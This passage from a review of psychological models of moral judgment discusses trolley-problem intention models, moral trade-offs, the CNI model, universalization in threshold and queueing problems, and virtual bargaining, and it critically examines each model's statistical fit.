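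Cushman (2013) suggests a different addition, based on a distinction between two ways of learning what to do. One attaches value to outcomes and uses a causal model to find actions that lead to them. The other attaches value directly to actions, without representing what makes them good or bad. A strong negative value on pushing people would explain judgments about the footbridge case. It would not explain judgments about the loop case, where the bystander makes the same movement as in the side-track case, unless hitting the man counts as a separate action within the plan.

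Intentions also matter in more ordinary cases. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) give the example of someone who raises a hand and hits a woman who has just stood up. An observer may blame the hitter more for raising the hand to hit her than for raising it to answer a question.

Moral grammar predicts new cases in a limited sense. Its rules contain no fitted numbers, so they can be applied to any story once someone has diagrammed its structure. But they classify an act only as "permissible" or "forbidden", which can't account for the difference between an act that 80% of people accept and one that 55% accept. The verdict also depends heavily on how the story is diagrammed.

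### Inferring intention from a causal diagram

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues calculate which outcomes are means and which are side effects, instead of labelling them. They represent each dilemma as an *influence diagram*, a chart of choices, events and payoffs with arrows from causes to effects. In the ordinary side-track case, arrows run from the switch to the trolley's route, then to who gets hit, who dies, and how much each death matters to the person at the switch. The model finds the choice with the highest expected payoff. It then finds the smallest set of outcomes whose removal from the diagram would change that choice, and counts those outcomes as intended.

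In the side-track case, the bystander would still throw the switch if the lone man weren't there, so his death is a side effect. Without the five, the bystander would have no reason to act, so saving them is intended. In the loop case, the bystander would have no reason to throw the switch if the trolley didn't hit the man, but the plan would still work if he survived the collision. Under the model, the bystander therefore intends to hit him but not to kill him.

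Onlookers don't know the motives of Hank, the person at the switch in the experiment, so the model also has to infer them. It starts with a 10% chance that he wants as many people dead as possible. If he doesn't, there is a 5% chance, separately for each track, that he wants the people on that track dead. There is also a 55% chance that he values loved ones more than strangers, in which case his brother counts as much as thirty strangers. The model multiplies each of these valuations by random noise. When Hank throws the switch, the model uses Bayes' rule to infer which motives best explain his choice.

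The predicted share of people who find the act permissible combines the probability $h$ that Hank intended harm with $\Delta$, the number of lives saved minus the number lost:

$$P(\text{permissible}) = 0.8\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-7(1-h-0.7)}} + 0.2\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.3\Delta}}$$

Suppose Hank diverts the trolley from five strangers towards one. If we ignore the tiny cost that the model attaches to throwing a switch, the published constants give a probability of 0.737 that he would do this. Of that, 0.060 comes from the possibility that he wants the lone man dead. So $h$ is 0.060/0.737, or about 8%. The intention part of the formula then gives 0.82 and the lives part gives 0.77, for a weighted total of 0.81. The same calculation for two other configurations shows what the inference about motives adds:

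| Hank saves | Hank kills | Chance he intended harm | Intention part | Lives part | Predicted approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five strangers | One stranger | 8% | 0.82 | 0.77 | 81% |
| One stranger | Five strangers | 49% | 0.21 | 0.23 | 22% |
| His brother | Five strangers | 17% | 0.72 | 0.23 | 62% |

When Hank kills five strangers to save one, malice explains his choice fairly well. If the person he saves is his brother, family loyalty explains it better, and predicted approval nearly triples although the number of deaths is the same. A weighted sum could also produce this result by giving the brother a very high weight, but it could not predict what people think Hank intended.

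The researchers asked 100 participants about eleven such configurations, each with one, two or five strangers or the brother on a track. Participants approved more often when Hank saved more people and killed fewer. They disapproved more when he killed his brother than when he killed a stranger to save the same number, and the more people he killed to save his brother, the less they approved. The model's predictions correlated with the participants' averages at 0.97 using five adjustable numbers and at 0.95 using three. The higher correlation corresponds to about 94% of the variance, which leaves little to explain, since chance alone can move an average of 100 yes-or-no answers by several percentage points.

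The fit is less impressive than it looks. The two curves in the formula contain four constants beyond the five counted. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also don't state whether the correlation covers only the eleven permissibility averages or includes the questions about intentions and norms, and they report no test on configurations that weren't used in the fitting.

A larger limitation is that all eleven configurations use the ordinary side track, so the correlation measures how well the model infers motives, not whether it correctly weighs harm as a means against harm as a side effect. For the loop, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues check only that the model predicts lower approval. If hitting the man counts as intended harm, the constants fitted to the side tracks would predict roughly 16% approval of the loop, but the paper doesn't compare this prediction with data. It also describes a new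 layout in which Hank's first switch sends the trolley towards five people and a second switch sends it onto an empty track. The model predicts approval of the first switch because it evaluates the whole plan, but the paper reports no judgments of this case.

The removal test itself has no fitted numbers, so it could predict the direction of people's judgments about many new stories. The exact percentages only describe the eleven cases.

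### Trading one value against another

A trolley question allows only two answers, so anyone who cares about both sparing bystanders and saving lives has to give up one completely. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues, 2022) uses a dilemma with options in between. Country A is certain to win a war against Country B. It can keep fighting conventionally, which will kill soldiers on both sides, or bomb B's cities, which will kill civilians but end the war sooner. Participants chose how many soldiers and how many civilians should die.

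The 21 scenarios put between 2 and 7 million soldiers at risk, and each civilian killed would save between 1.17 and 7 soldiers. All 1,745 American participants answered the scenarios in two versions. In the baseline version, B's civilians opposed the war and the armies had forced the soldiers to join. In the other version, either the civilians supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered.

Guzmán and colleagues propose that people weigh the two kinds of lives in a "rightness function" and choose the available option that scores highest. They used a standard formula from economics, with $c$ for surviving civilians and $s$ for surviving soldiers:

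$$v = \alpha^{1/\sigma}\,c^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma} + (1-\alpha)^{1/\sigma}\,s^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}$$

The weight on civilians is $\alpha$, and $\sigma$ measures how strongly the choice responds to the number of soldiers that each civilian death would save. If $S$ soldiers are at risk and saving all of them would cost $C$ civilian lives, the best number of soldiers to save is

$$s^* = S\cdot\frac{1-\alpha}{1-\alpha+\alpha\,(S/C)^{1-\sigma}}$$

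For example, suppose 6 million soldiers are at risk and saving them all would kill 4 million civilians. With the baseline estimates ($\alpha = 0.61$, $\sigma = 1.99$), the formula predicts that 49% of the soldiers, or 2.9 million, are saved. When the soldiers volunteered, $\alpha$ rises to 0.80 and the predicted number saved falls to 1.6 million. When the civilians supported the war, $\alpha$ falls to 0.49 and the number rises to 3.6 million. The value of $\sigma$ stays close to 2 throughout.

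With six parameters, the formula reached an R² of 0.9975 on 63 averages, one for each scenario in each version. That figure is slightly too high. The published error and parameters imply that the analysis measured variation from zero instead of from the mean, and measuring it from the mean gives about 0.99. Part of this fit is automatic, because more soldiers can survive when more are at risk. For the share of soldiers saved, the same errors would still leave about 98% of the variance explained. Each average covers at least 845 people, so it contains very little noise.

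However, the formula describes an average that may fit few individuals. In the baseline version, 64% of participants chose a compromise at least once, 17% always saved the most lives, 14% always spared the civilians, and the rest alternated between the extremes. A mixture of such people can produce a smooth average even if none of them follows the formula.

To study individuals, Guzmán and colleagues counted violations of a consistency rule, the generalized axiom of revealed preference. Suppose that in one of their scenarios, a participant chooses to spare 1 million civilians and save 3 million soldiers rather than spare no civilians and save 7 million soldiers. In another, she chooses to spare no civilians and save 6 million soldiers rather than spare 1 million civilians and save 4 million soldiers. These choices conflict because sparing the civilians has a better outcome in the second scenario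 than in the first, with 1 million more soldiers saved, while sparing none has a worse outcome, with 1 million fewer saved.

A participant could commit up to 152 such violations. Random answers produced a median of 61. Simulated answers produced 45 when they responded to the number of soldiers saved per civilian as the sample did on average. In the baseline version, 71% of participants committed none. People who always choose the same extreme can't commit any, so those who compromised are the better test of consistency. Of these, 59% also committed none.

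The result counts against an influential theory by the psychologist Joshua Greene, in which people have an emotional alarm that makes harming bystanders feel forbidden and use a separate reasoning process to count lives. According to Greene and the psychologist Fiery Cushman, people can't negotiate between the prohibition and other values. If they are right, compromises should be rare mistakes and would have produced many violations. Greene has since debated the finding with the researchers, and Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) maintain in *Reply to Greene* that no version of his theory can explain consistent compromises.

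Their further claim that no inflexible rule could produce such compromises is too strong. Someone who always saved half of each group would pass the consistency test, apart from rounding, because this maximises the product of the two numbers saved. On average, participants' choices varied more across scenarios than this rule would predict, but some of the consistent individuals may have been following it. Consistency also shows only that some function could reproduce a person's choices, and that function might need many more than two parameters.

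Guzmán and colleagues predicted in advance that volunteering soldiers would shift answers towards sparing civilians, and that civilians who supported the war would shift them the other way. They estimated the sizes of those shifts from the data. The formula could make predictions for a new exchange rate between soldiers and civilians in any of the three versions, although they didn't hold any scenarios back to test this. A war in which both groups were willing would need a new value of $\alpha$, which the model doesn't provide.

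### Values measured before the choice

In *Moral judgments are value-based decisions driven by culturally stable valuations*, Cohen, Quinlan and Liu (2023) used values that other people had given in a different task, whereas the models so far got their weights by fitting moral judgments. American students had assigned numbers to various people and things by comparison with a chimpanzee worth 1,000 points. Their answers give each role, such as nun, thief or astronaut, a spread of values. The more two spreads overlap, the harder it should be to choose between those two people.

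They model the choice itself as a random walk. Evidence moves up or down in noisy steps until it reaches one of two boundaries, which stand for acting and doing nothing. When the values overlap little, the walk moves quickly to the boundary for saving the more highly valued person. When they overlap a lot, it takes longer and ends at the wrong boundary more often. The model therefore predicts both the choice and the response time. For people reluctant to intervene, the walk starts closer to the "do nothing" boundary.

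British and Chinese students then faced the same bare dilemma many times. One person or group was about to die, and the student could save them, but another person or group would die instead. Each side had one person in the first experiment and between one and 53 people in the other two.

| Sample | Students analysed | Fitted parameters | R² | R² in cross-validation | Shift towards doing nothing |
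|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British, individuals | 32 | 5 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 10% |
| British, groups | 58 | 4 | 0.91 | 0.89 | none |
| Chinese, groups | 39 | 5 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 57% |

In cross-validation, the researchers fitted the model to part of the data and tested it on the rest, so the model's flexibility alone does not explain these scores. The American values also predicted choices much better than group size did. In the British group experiment, the difference in group size explained 34% of the variance in how often students saved the larger group, while a regression using the values explained 87%. The second regression had more terms, but that is unlikely to account for such a large gap.

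The high scores apply to very coarse averages. Cohen and colleagues rounded each overlap to the nearest tenth and pooled all pairs with the same overlap, distinguishing only whether the more valuable side would die by default. That leaves at most 22 averages for choices, plus those for response times. If British students valued nuns more than Americans did and judges less, the errors could cancel within a pool. The results support broadly similar rankings across the three countries, but they don't show that the American values predict responses to each pair of victims.

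The researchers also removed students who chose the more valuable side no more than half the time, assuming they weren't paying attention. But someone who refuses on principle to intervene would also choose the more valuable side about half the time, because that side is only sometimes the one in danger. The rule removed only six students across the three experiments, but it excludes people whose answers least fit the theory.

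This is the strongest case so far of predicting new judgments, because the values came from different people doing a different task in another country. But the starting bias was fitted separately to each sample, and without it, R² for the Chinese students fell from 0.93 to 0.32. In the model, the two countries differ in their reluctance to act, but the model could not have predicted how strong that reluctance would be.

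It also isn't clear how far values measured with one question will carry over to others. In *Moral preference reversals*, six studies with 719 participants, Landy, Lemli and colleagues found that people's judgments of which of two acts is more moral can reverse depending on how the experimenter asks. Cohen and colleagues asked students only what they would do, and always about the same kind of act. Their model has values for the victims but none for using someone as a means, so it would need an adjustment to distinguish the footbridge case from the switch case.

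### Separating consequences, norms and inaction

In a standard trolley dilemma, a refusal to act could come from respect for a rule against killing or from a general reluctance to do anything. *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas* (Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) introduced the *CNI model*, which is meant to separate these two explanations. Its three parameters are sensitivity to consequences ($C$), sensitivity to norms ($N$) and a general preference for inaction ($I$).

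The model needs four versions of each dilemma. In *Invariance violations and the CNI model of moral judgments*, Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer use the example of a doctor whose new vaccine requires infecting 100 people, all of whom will die. Depending on the version, the vaccine will save about 500 people or only about 100. In two versions, the doctor decides whether to infect the 100. In the other two, the plan is already under way and the doctor can veto it. The norm against killing favours inaction in the first pair and action in the second.

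The model assumes that a person goes through a decision tree. With probability $C$, the consequences settle the answer. If they don't, the norm settles it with probability $N$. If neither does, the person chooses inaction with probability $I$ and action otherwise. The chance of reaching the last step and then acting is

$$b = (1-C)(1-N)(1-I)$$

Adding up the branches that end in action gives one equation per version:

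| Consequences favour | Norm favours | Probability of acting |
|---|---|---|
| Acting | Not acting | $C + b$ |
| Not acting | Not acting | $b$ |
| Acting | Acting | $C + (1-C)N + b$ |
| Not acting | Acting | $(1-C)N + b$ |

Suppose people act in 50%, 20%, 74% and 44% of cases, in the order of the table. The first two rates differ by $C$, so $C$ is 0.30. The second and fourth differ by $(1-C)N$, or 0.24, so $N$ is 0.24/0.70, or about 0.34. The 20% in the second row is $b$, which makes $I$ about 0.57, a slight preference for inaction. Real response rates never match the equations exactly, so researchers estimate the parameters by maximum likelihood or Bayesian methods. They then test whether $C$ and $N$ differ from zero and whether $I$ differs from 0.5.

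Three parameters can match almost any set of four rates in which consequences make the same difference in both pairs, meaning that the first rate minus the second equals the third minus the fourth. A good fit to the average rates is therefore weak evidence for the tree. It shows that consequences and norms have roughly additive effects on the rate of acting, which many other models would also predict.

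The model is more useful for comparing people or conditions. Earlier studies had found that people with more psychopathic traits give more "utilitarian" answers to standard dilemmas. With the CNI model, researchers usually find that such people are less sensitive to norms, and often to consequences too. In Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer's sample of 486 people, psychopathy correlated at −0.67 with $N$ and at −0.44 with $C$. This suggests that willingness to sacrifice someone often doesn't come from concern for the greater good. Other researchers have used the model to test the effects of instructions. PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* describes studies in which participants either thought about reasons or relied on intuition before judging 48 dilemmas. But such comparisons can give inconsistent results, as Nadarevic, Klein and Dierolf (2021) found in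 two preregistered studies of whether people judge differently in a foreign language (*Does foreign language alter moral judgments*).

The CNI model is little help in predicting which acts people will accept. The numbers in a dilemma don't enter its equations, so it can't predict how answers would change if the vaccine saved 5,000 people instead of 500. It summarizes the answers to a set of dilemmas as three tendencies, so researchers need new data to apply it to a new dilemma.

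### Do the parameters mean the same thing in every version?

The model uses the same $N$ for forbidden acts and vetoes, and the same $C$ for all four versions. Jonathan Baron and Geoffrey Goodwin objected in 2020 that the versions differ in other ways. Overruling a colleague may hurt feelings or weaken lines of authority, so people can have reasons not to veto that are unrelated to the norm against killing. Their follow-up, *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, adds that the method depends on a substantial number of "perverse" answers, which go against both consequences and norms. They think many of these come from people who read an ambiguous story differently from the experimenters. In the vaccine story, for example, the version supposed to favour leaving people uninfected has a vaccine that kills 100 and saves about 100, which is a tie. If psychopathic traits affect how people read the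 stories, those traits could shift the parameters without any change in moral sensitivity.

In *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making*, Gawronski, Conway and colleagues (2020) replied that the original critique misunderstood key aspects of the model. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer think the reply dealt with the objections about the interpretation of the parameters and the order of the dilemmas, but not with the assumption that the parameters stay the same across versions of a dilemma. No one had tested that assumption directly when the reply was published.

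With only four rates, researchers can't estimate separate parameters for each version. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer addressed this by letting participants skip a dilemma when they were undecided. Each version then has three possible responses, which gives eight independent rates in total. They compared a model with one $C$ and one $N$ to a model with four values of $C$ and two of $N$. Both models also had an inaction parameter and a new skipping parameter.

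The assumption failed. Norms had more influence when participants could veto someone else's plan than when they decided on the harmful act themselves (a difference in $N$ of 0.16, 95% interval 0.04 to 0.27). Baron and Goodwin's argument about authority and hurt feelings implies the opposite. This may be because asking whether to veto a plan suggests that something is wrong with it. Consequences also had less influence in one of the veto versions than in the other three versions, by 10 to 14 percentage points. Both parameters varied again in a second experiment.

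The larger model's expected accuracy on new answers was higher by more than five standard errors. But it has eight parameters for eight rates, so it comes close to just restating the average answers. Both models still failed checks of whether they could reproduce the observed averages and the variation between people, although the smaller one failed more badly. The correlations with psychopathy also came from the smaller model, but the researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the analysis with separate parameters. Their results therefore cast more doubt on the exact values of $C$ and $N$ than on the main finding about psychopathy.

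The original tree also can't represent a person who feels torn. When both consequences and norms influence someone, it assumes the person always follows the consequences. *Norm conflicts and morality* (Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer, 2026) proposes a model in which people may notice the conflict and then either skip the dilemma or resolve it, favouring consequences with probability $C/(C+N)$. With the parameters from the example above, people would favour consequences in 47% of resolved conflicts instead of all of them. The paper reports that people experience more conflict in some versions of a dilemma than in others, which the CNI model can't account for.

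The 2026 study also presents each of twelve stories in two versions, with the victim's death as either a means or a side effect, and fits separate values of $C$ and $N$ to each version. This measures how much the distinction matters in those stories. Unlike the causal diagrams of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, this method can't determine whether the harm in a new story is a means or a side effect.

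## When do people judge an act by asking what if everyone did it?

Every trolley dilemma involves a death, so models of those judgments can start from the harm and infer who intended it and which norm it breaks. But people also condemn acts that harm nobody. Many think it is wrong not to vote, although abstaining is legal and one vote almost never decides a national election. When asked why, they often reply, "What if everybody did that?"

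In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Sydney Levine and four colleagues proposed in 2020 that some people judge an act by asking "what if everyone did it?" On their account, people imagine a world in which everyone feels *free* to do the act, rather than one in which everyone does it. Society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, yet nobody objects to dentists. Dentistry passes the test because few people want to be dentists. The judgment therefore depends on the number of *interested parties*, meaning everyone who would do the act if they thought it was morally allowed.

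### Acts that are harmless until many people do them

Universalization often gives the same answer as simpler ways of judging. Each armed robbery does about the same amount of harm, so a model based only on the consequences of one robbery will classify it as wrong. Such a model will also classify driving on the left as wrong where everyone else drives on the right. To tell the theories apart, Levine and colleagues used *threshold problems*, in which an act harms nobody if a few people do it but harms everyone if many do.

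The main example is a story about twenty people on holiday at a lake, one of whom, John, wants to use a new fishing hook. Nothing bad happens if fewer than three of them use it, but the fish population will collapse by the end of the summer if more than seven do. Let $U(n)$ be everyone's total welfare when $n$ people use the hook. Then $U(1)$ is at least as high as $U(0)$, because John catches more fish and nobody else catches fewer, but $U(20)$ is far lower.

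The universalization model compares a world in which nobody uses the hook with one in which all $n_i$ interested parties do:

$$P(\text{acceptable}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\tau\,(U(0)-U(n_i))+\beta}}$$

It has two adjustable numbers. The first, $\beta$, sets how often people approve when the two worlds are equally good, and $\tau$ sets how sharply approval falls as the second world gets worse. The rival models use different information:

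| Model | What determines the judgment | Effect of more interested parties |
|---|---|---|
| Universalization | $U(0)$ compared with $U(n_i)$ | Approval drops once they exceed the threshold |
| Outcome | Welfare now compared with welfare if one more person acts | None |
| Pessimistic outcome | $U(n_i)$ compared with $U(n_i+1)$ | Approval drops only near the threshold |
| Rule | Whether a rule forbids the act | None |
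| Norm | The share of people who think the act is wrong | None directly, and the threshold is irrelevant |

The pessimistic model assumes that everyone who wants the hook will eventually use it. Under that assumption, one more hook makes a difference only if the fish population is close to collapse. If nineteen others are going to use the hook, the fish population will collapse whatever John does.

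### Changing the number of interested people and the threshold

In one experiment, John asks the other nineteen whether they want to catch more fish. In one version, none of them do. In the other, all of them would like to use the hook, but each has decided not to because they worry about the fish. In both versions, John knows that nobody else will use it, so his hook will do no damage. 76% of participants found it acceptable for him to use the hook when nobody else was interested, compared with 44% when everyone was. Stories about mushrooms, birds, rabbits and clams gave similar results.

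The outcome and rule models predict no difference between the versions. The pessimistic model also predicts none, because zero and nineteen are both well outside the threshold range. The norm model could explain the result, since nineteen people who want the hook but refrain from using it may suggest that using it is wrong.

A second experiment therefore kept the neighbours the same and varied how many hooks the fish population could withstand. All the neighbours were interested in the hook but committed to traditional fishing, and none knew whether it could endanger the fish. John's plan was acceptable to 93% of participants when no number of hooks could harm the fish, compared with 51% when more than five would destroy the population. The norm model can't explain this difference, because the neighbours' attitudes were identical in both cases.

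Another experiment tested whose welfare counts. John now runs a tour boat and wants to use a motor oil that would kill the fish if everyone used it. In a separate group, 88% thought that John himself would be no worse off if everyone did. Approval was still lower when the fishermen were interested in the oil (42%) than when they weren't (71%). Participants seem to have considered everyone who used the lake, not just whether John's plan would defeat its own purpose if others copied it. Some philosophers interpret Kant's version of the test in that second way.

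These experiments support the direction of the model's predictions but not its formula, because $\tau$ and $\beta$ can be set to reproduce almost any pair of percentages. For example, if we set the loss of welfare from a collapse at 1, $\tau = 1.39$ and $\beta = -1.15$ reproduce the 76% and 44% exactly. Based on the published effect sizes, the version a participant read explains only about 10% of the variance in single answers in the first experiment and 23% in the second.

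Participants also judged possible reasons why an act was wrong. For threshold problems, they found "if everyone did that, the outcome would be bad" convincing in 77% of responses, and "because that harmed someone" in 20%. But they also found the first reason convincing in 52% of responses about acts such as hitting a person. People accept this reason even for acts they would condemn anyway, so their endorsement is weaker evidence than the changes in their judgments.

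Many participants never made it into these results. The researchers excluded those who failed control questions, including questions about whether they accepted the story's premises:

| Experiment | Recruited | Excluded | Share excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of interested parties | 1,000 | 394 | 39% |
| Presence of a threshold | 431 | 181 | 42% |
| Tour boat | 840 | 284 | 34% |
| Fine-grained study | 700 | 350 | 50% |

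These exclusions are reasonable because a participant who doubts that the neighbours will refrain may reject John's plan for its likely consequences, and the experiment could not distinguish that from universalization. However, the percentages describe only people who understood and accepted an unusual premise. Outside the laboratory, people rarely know that everyone else who is tempted will refrain.

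### Most people's answers don't change

The fine-grained study showed each participant the same story six times, with 0, 2, 7, 8, 13 or 19 other people interested. For half the participants, damage to the fish began at around four hooks and was complete at seven. For the other half, the range was about ten to thirteen. In each group, approval fell fastest where the number of interested people passed that group's damage threshold.

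This pattern came from the 27% of participants, about 95 people, who varied their answers. Another 55% approved every time, and the remaining 18% disapproved every time. Someone who saw each participant's first answer and predicted that they would repeat it five times would be completely right about 73% of the sample, without using any information about the fishing scenario.

The 27% whose answers varied didn't all answer at random, because random answers wouldn't fall at one point in one group and at a later point in the other. The 18% who always disapproved may have been judging outcomes, since 14.6% of people in a separate group thought that even one hook would make things worse.

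Levine and colleagues fitted their formula only to the 27%. They compared idealised utilities, which stay constant on either side of the threshold, with measured utilities, which came from another group of participants who rated how much better or worse off the fishermen would be with various numbers of hooks. The measured utilities gave an AIC of 609 and the idealised ones 621. Both versions have two parameters, so the difference is entirely due to fit, and the measured utilities make the observed answers about 400 times as likely as the idealised ones do. The same $\tau$ and $\beta$ also worked for both thresholds, which is a more demanding test than reproducing two percentages.

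But these AIC values compare only two versions of universalization, not its rivals. For the norm model, the researchers tested whether adding the threshold improved a regression on the number of interested people, and it did (p = 0.013). The absolute fit is also moderate. If the likelihood covers six answers from each of about 95 people, the better version's loss is roughly 0.77 bits per answer, compared with 1 bit for a coin flip. The model therefore leaves much of the variation in individual answers unpredicted, even though it closely matches the averages.

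The formula could fit the other 73% if each of them had an extreme value of $\beta$, but that value would only restate their answers. So the study precisely describes how a minority judges one kind of case, which the researchers chose because it reveals universalization. The two earlier experiments suggest a similar or somewhat larger minority. Approval differed by 32 percentage points in the first and 42 in the second, although the paper puts the second figure at about 35%.

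Levine and her colleagues do not propose universalization as the only or dominant mechanism of moral judgment, and they leave open how widely people use it outside threshold problems. They also don't know whether the same people always universalize or whether everyone does so occasionally. Their model doesn't explain how people choose the principle to universalize. John's act could fall under a principle that lets everyone use the hook, only people called John use it, or people use it only on a particular day. The stories make the first principle the obvious choice, and they also give the number of interested people and the location of the threshold.

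Outside the laboratory, people may lack some of this information. In MIT News' *How we make moral decisions*, Levine suggests that people may fail to universalize about climate change because they don't know enough about the harm their actions could cause.

The evidence from children is weaker still. The researchers told children aged 4 to 11 about a child who wants to take a stone from a path for a collection. In one version no other child wants a stone, and in the other all of them do. MIT News reported that most of the children thought taking a stone was wrong when everyone wanted one and permissible when only one child did. However, among the 180 children who judged two such stories, 143 gave the same answer to both, only 26 changed their answer in the predicted direction, and 11 changed it in the opposite direction. The difference between the versions was still statistically significant.

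### When is it acceptable to leave a queue?

*When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022) tested universalization in a more familiar setting, waiting in line, where a rule against cutting already exists and people have to decide when to allow exceptions. The study asked about 25 situations at a deli, an airport and a bathroom. In one, a customer who has dropped a spoon might go straight to the cashier for another. After excluding 106 of 407 participants, the researchers compared yes-or-no judgments with the same people's ratings of how the act would affect others. The judgments correlated most strongly with ratings of how well off people would be "if everyone who was in this situation cut in line".

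That question also tells participants which principle to universalize. A rule that lets customers who drop their spoons skip the queue does little harm because few do, but the queue would break down if anyone in a hurry could skip it. People might also adjust their ratings to justify their judgments. The order of the two sets of questions had no detectable effect, but that doesn't rule this out.

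Later experiments used short videos of a game in which eight characters queue for water, and each scores more points the sooner they bring back a full bucket. Participants had to work out for themselves what would happen if everyone left the queue. In *Flexibility in Moral Cognition* (Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine, 2022), some maps had a single well or narrow access to a stream, so a queue kept things fair, while others had enough water access for everyone to go at once. When one character left the queue, participants approved in 28% of trials on maps that needed a queue and 89% on maps that didn't.

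On the maps that needed a queue, approval rose to 57% when three or four characters left and to 72% when all eight did. Universalization alone can't explain this rise, because the result of everyone feeling free to leave doesn't depend on how many actually leave. Participants may have thought breaking a rule is less serious when others are already ignoring it, or that there is little point in waiting in a queue that no longer exists.

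### Combining universalization with actual outcomes

Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *When it is not out of line to get out of line*, replaced the division into two kinds of map with a numerical measure of universalizability. In their simulation, all eight characters leave the queue and head for the water. At every step, each one plans the shortest route from where it is, treating the others as fixed obstacles. Where access is narrow, the characters get in each other's way. The researchers ran the simulation five times per map and calculated how much time the group gained or lost compared with an orderly queue.

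They also took four measures of what happened when just one character left: the total time the group saved, the extra delay for those who lost time, the number of places that others lost, and the change in the gap between the first and last to finish. Forty-nine participants watched videos of 39 maps and rated the act from −50 (completely unacceptable) to 50 (completely acceptable). The table shows how well each measure predicts the average ratings by itself and how well the other four predict them together.

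| Measure | Correlation by itself | Variance explained by itself | Variance explained by the other four | AIC of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total time saved | 0.73 | 53% | 73% | 322.7 |
| Extra delay | −0.67 | 45% | 77% | 316.5 |
| Universalizability | 0.65 | 42% | 70% | 326.2 |
| Places lost | −0.63 | 40% | 69% | 328.1 |
| Inequality | 0.17 | 3% | 76% | 318.0 |

All five measures together correlate with the ratings at 0.89, explaining 79% of the variance, with an AIC of 314.3. Universalizability is only the third-best predictor by itself, but removing it lowers the explained variance by 9 percentage points, more than removing any other measure except places lost. It therefore adds information that the actual outcomes don't provide. On one map, for instance, a character who enters a narrow passage ahead of the queue improves the group's total time and does others very little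 harm, yet participants condemn the act, which would jam the passage if everyone did it.

These percentages are based on averages for 39 maps that Kwon and colleagues designed to separate the theories. They fitted five weights to those averages and did not test the weights on new maps. A standard correction for the number of predictors lowers the explained variance to 76% with universalizability and 67% without it, so universalizability still improves the fit. They don't report a noise ceiling, so we can't tell how much of the remaining variance a better model could explain.

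The individual weights are less trustworthy than the overall fit because the measures overlap. The weight on extra delay is negative when the model leaves out total time saved and positive when it includes it. In the full model, greater inequality even goes with more favourable ratings. The paper describes all five predictors as significant, but its table shows that extra delay is not.

It is also unclear from the ratings whether people evaluate the imagined world by adding up everyone's welfare, as a utilitarian might, or by looking for individuals who would have reason to object, as a contractualist might. A version of the model that measures universalizability by the extra delay to those who lose out, instead of the total time saved, fits almost as well (an AIC of 315.8).

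Another 50 participants rated how well things would go if everyone felt free to leave. Their average ratings correlated with the simulation at 0.84, so people can predict the result of a fairly complicated scramble without help. But some ratings changed with how well things went for the one character who actually left, even when the map stayed the same, so people base their predictions partly on what happened in that one case.

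When the researchers fitted the five measures to each participant separately, universalizability was a significant predictor for 64% of them. That is more than twice the 27% who varied their answers about the fishing hook, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because a sliding scale can register slight changes of opinion that a yes-or-no question would miss. Participants in the queue study also had no single answer they could apply to every case, and all of them accepted leaving the queue on at least some maps.

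According to *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025), van Leeuwen and Alger found in 2024 that a model combining universalization with concern for other players' payoffs also explained behaviour in economic games better than a model with only one of them. *How universal is universalization?* used a video game without language to study how 2,652 people in 20 countries judged rule-breaking. Universalization played an important role in every country, but its strength varied, so weights fitted in one country may not predict judgments in another.

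## Do imagined agreements predict when breaking a rule is acceptable?

Asking what would happen if everyone did the same works well for queues and fisheries, where many people face the same choice. It helps less when an act affects one particular person. Taking coffee grounds from a colleague's desk breaks a rule against stealing, but Awad and colleagues suggest it may be fine if you know she would consent, since she will sometimes run out of coffee too. People may judge such cases by virtual bargaining, which means imagining the deal the two sides would reach if they could talk.

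The idea comes from research on how people coordinate without talking. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *When rules are over-ruled*, explain it with a game in which two players each choose A or B. If both choose A, the first player gets 10 and the second gets 9. If both choose B, they get 1 and 11. If their choices differ, they get nothing. Neither player gains by switching alone from a matching pair, so the usual test in game theory doesn't determine which pair to expect. But the first player would never accept B in a negotiation, and both players can see this, so both choose A.

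Levine and her colleagues extend this to morality. On their account, people sometimes judge whether breaking a rule is acceptable by predicting whether everyone affected would agree to the breach if they could discuss it.

### Adding gains or multiplying them

To make such predictions, a model has to say which deal people would reach. One common answer is the *Nash product*, named after the mathematician John Nash. It multiplies the gains of everyone involved and picks the option with the highest result, whereas a utilitarian adds the gains up. Suppose two people can choose between these options, and get nothing if they fail to agree:

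| First person's gain | Second person's gain | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

The first option has the larger sum, but the second has the larger product. If one person gains almost nothing from a deal, the product stays small. This makes sense because that person has little reason to accept the deal.

The ranking by product also doesn't depend on the units we use to measure each person's gains. If we count the second person's gains in units a tenth as large, the options become (9, 10) and (4, 40). The second option now has the larger sum, 44 to 19, and still has the larger product, 160 to 90. Someone using the product therefore doesn't need to know how one person's benefits compare with another's, but a utilitarian, who uses the sum, does.

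For groups of different sizes, with $u_a$ for the benefit to group $a$ and $b_a$ for its share of the population, the two scores are

$$\text{sum} = \sum_a b_a u_a \qquad\qquad \text{product} = \prod_a u_a^{\,b_a}$$

Maximising the product of people's benefits is the same as maximising the sum of their logarithms, so doubling one person's benefit from 1 to 2 counts as much as doubling another's from 50 to 100. A utilitarian who thought that each extra unit of benefit matters less, at exactly this rate, would make the same choices. A preference for the product therefore doesn't prove that people are imagining agreements.

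### Which of the two do people prefer?

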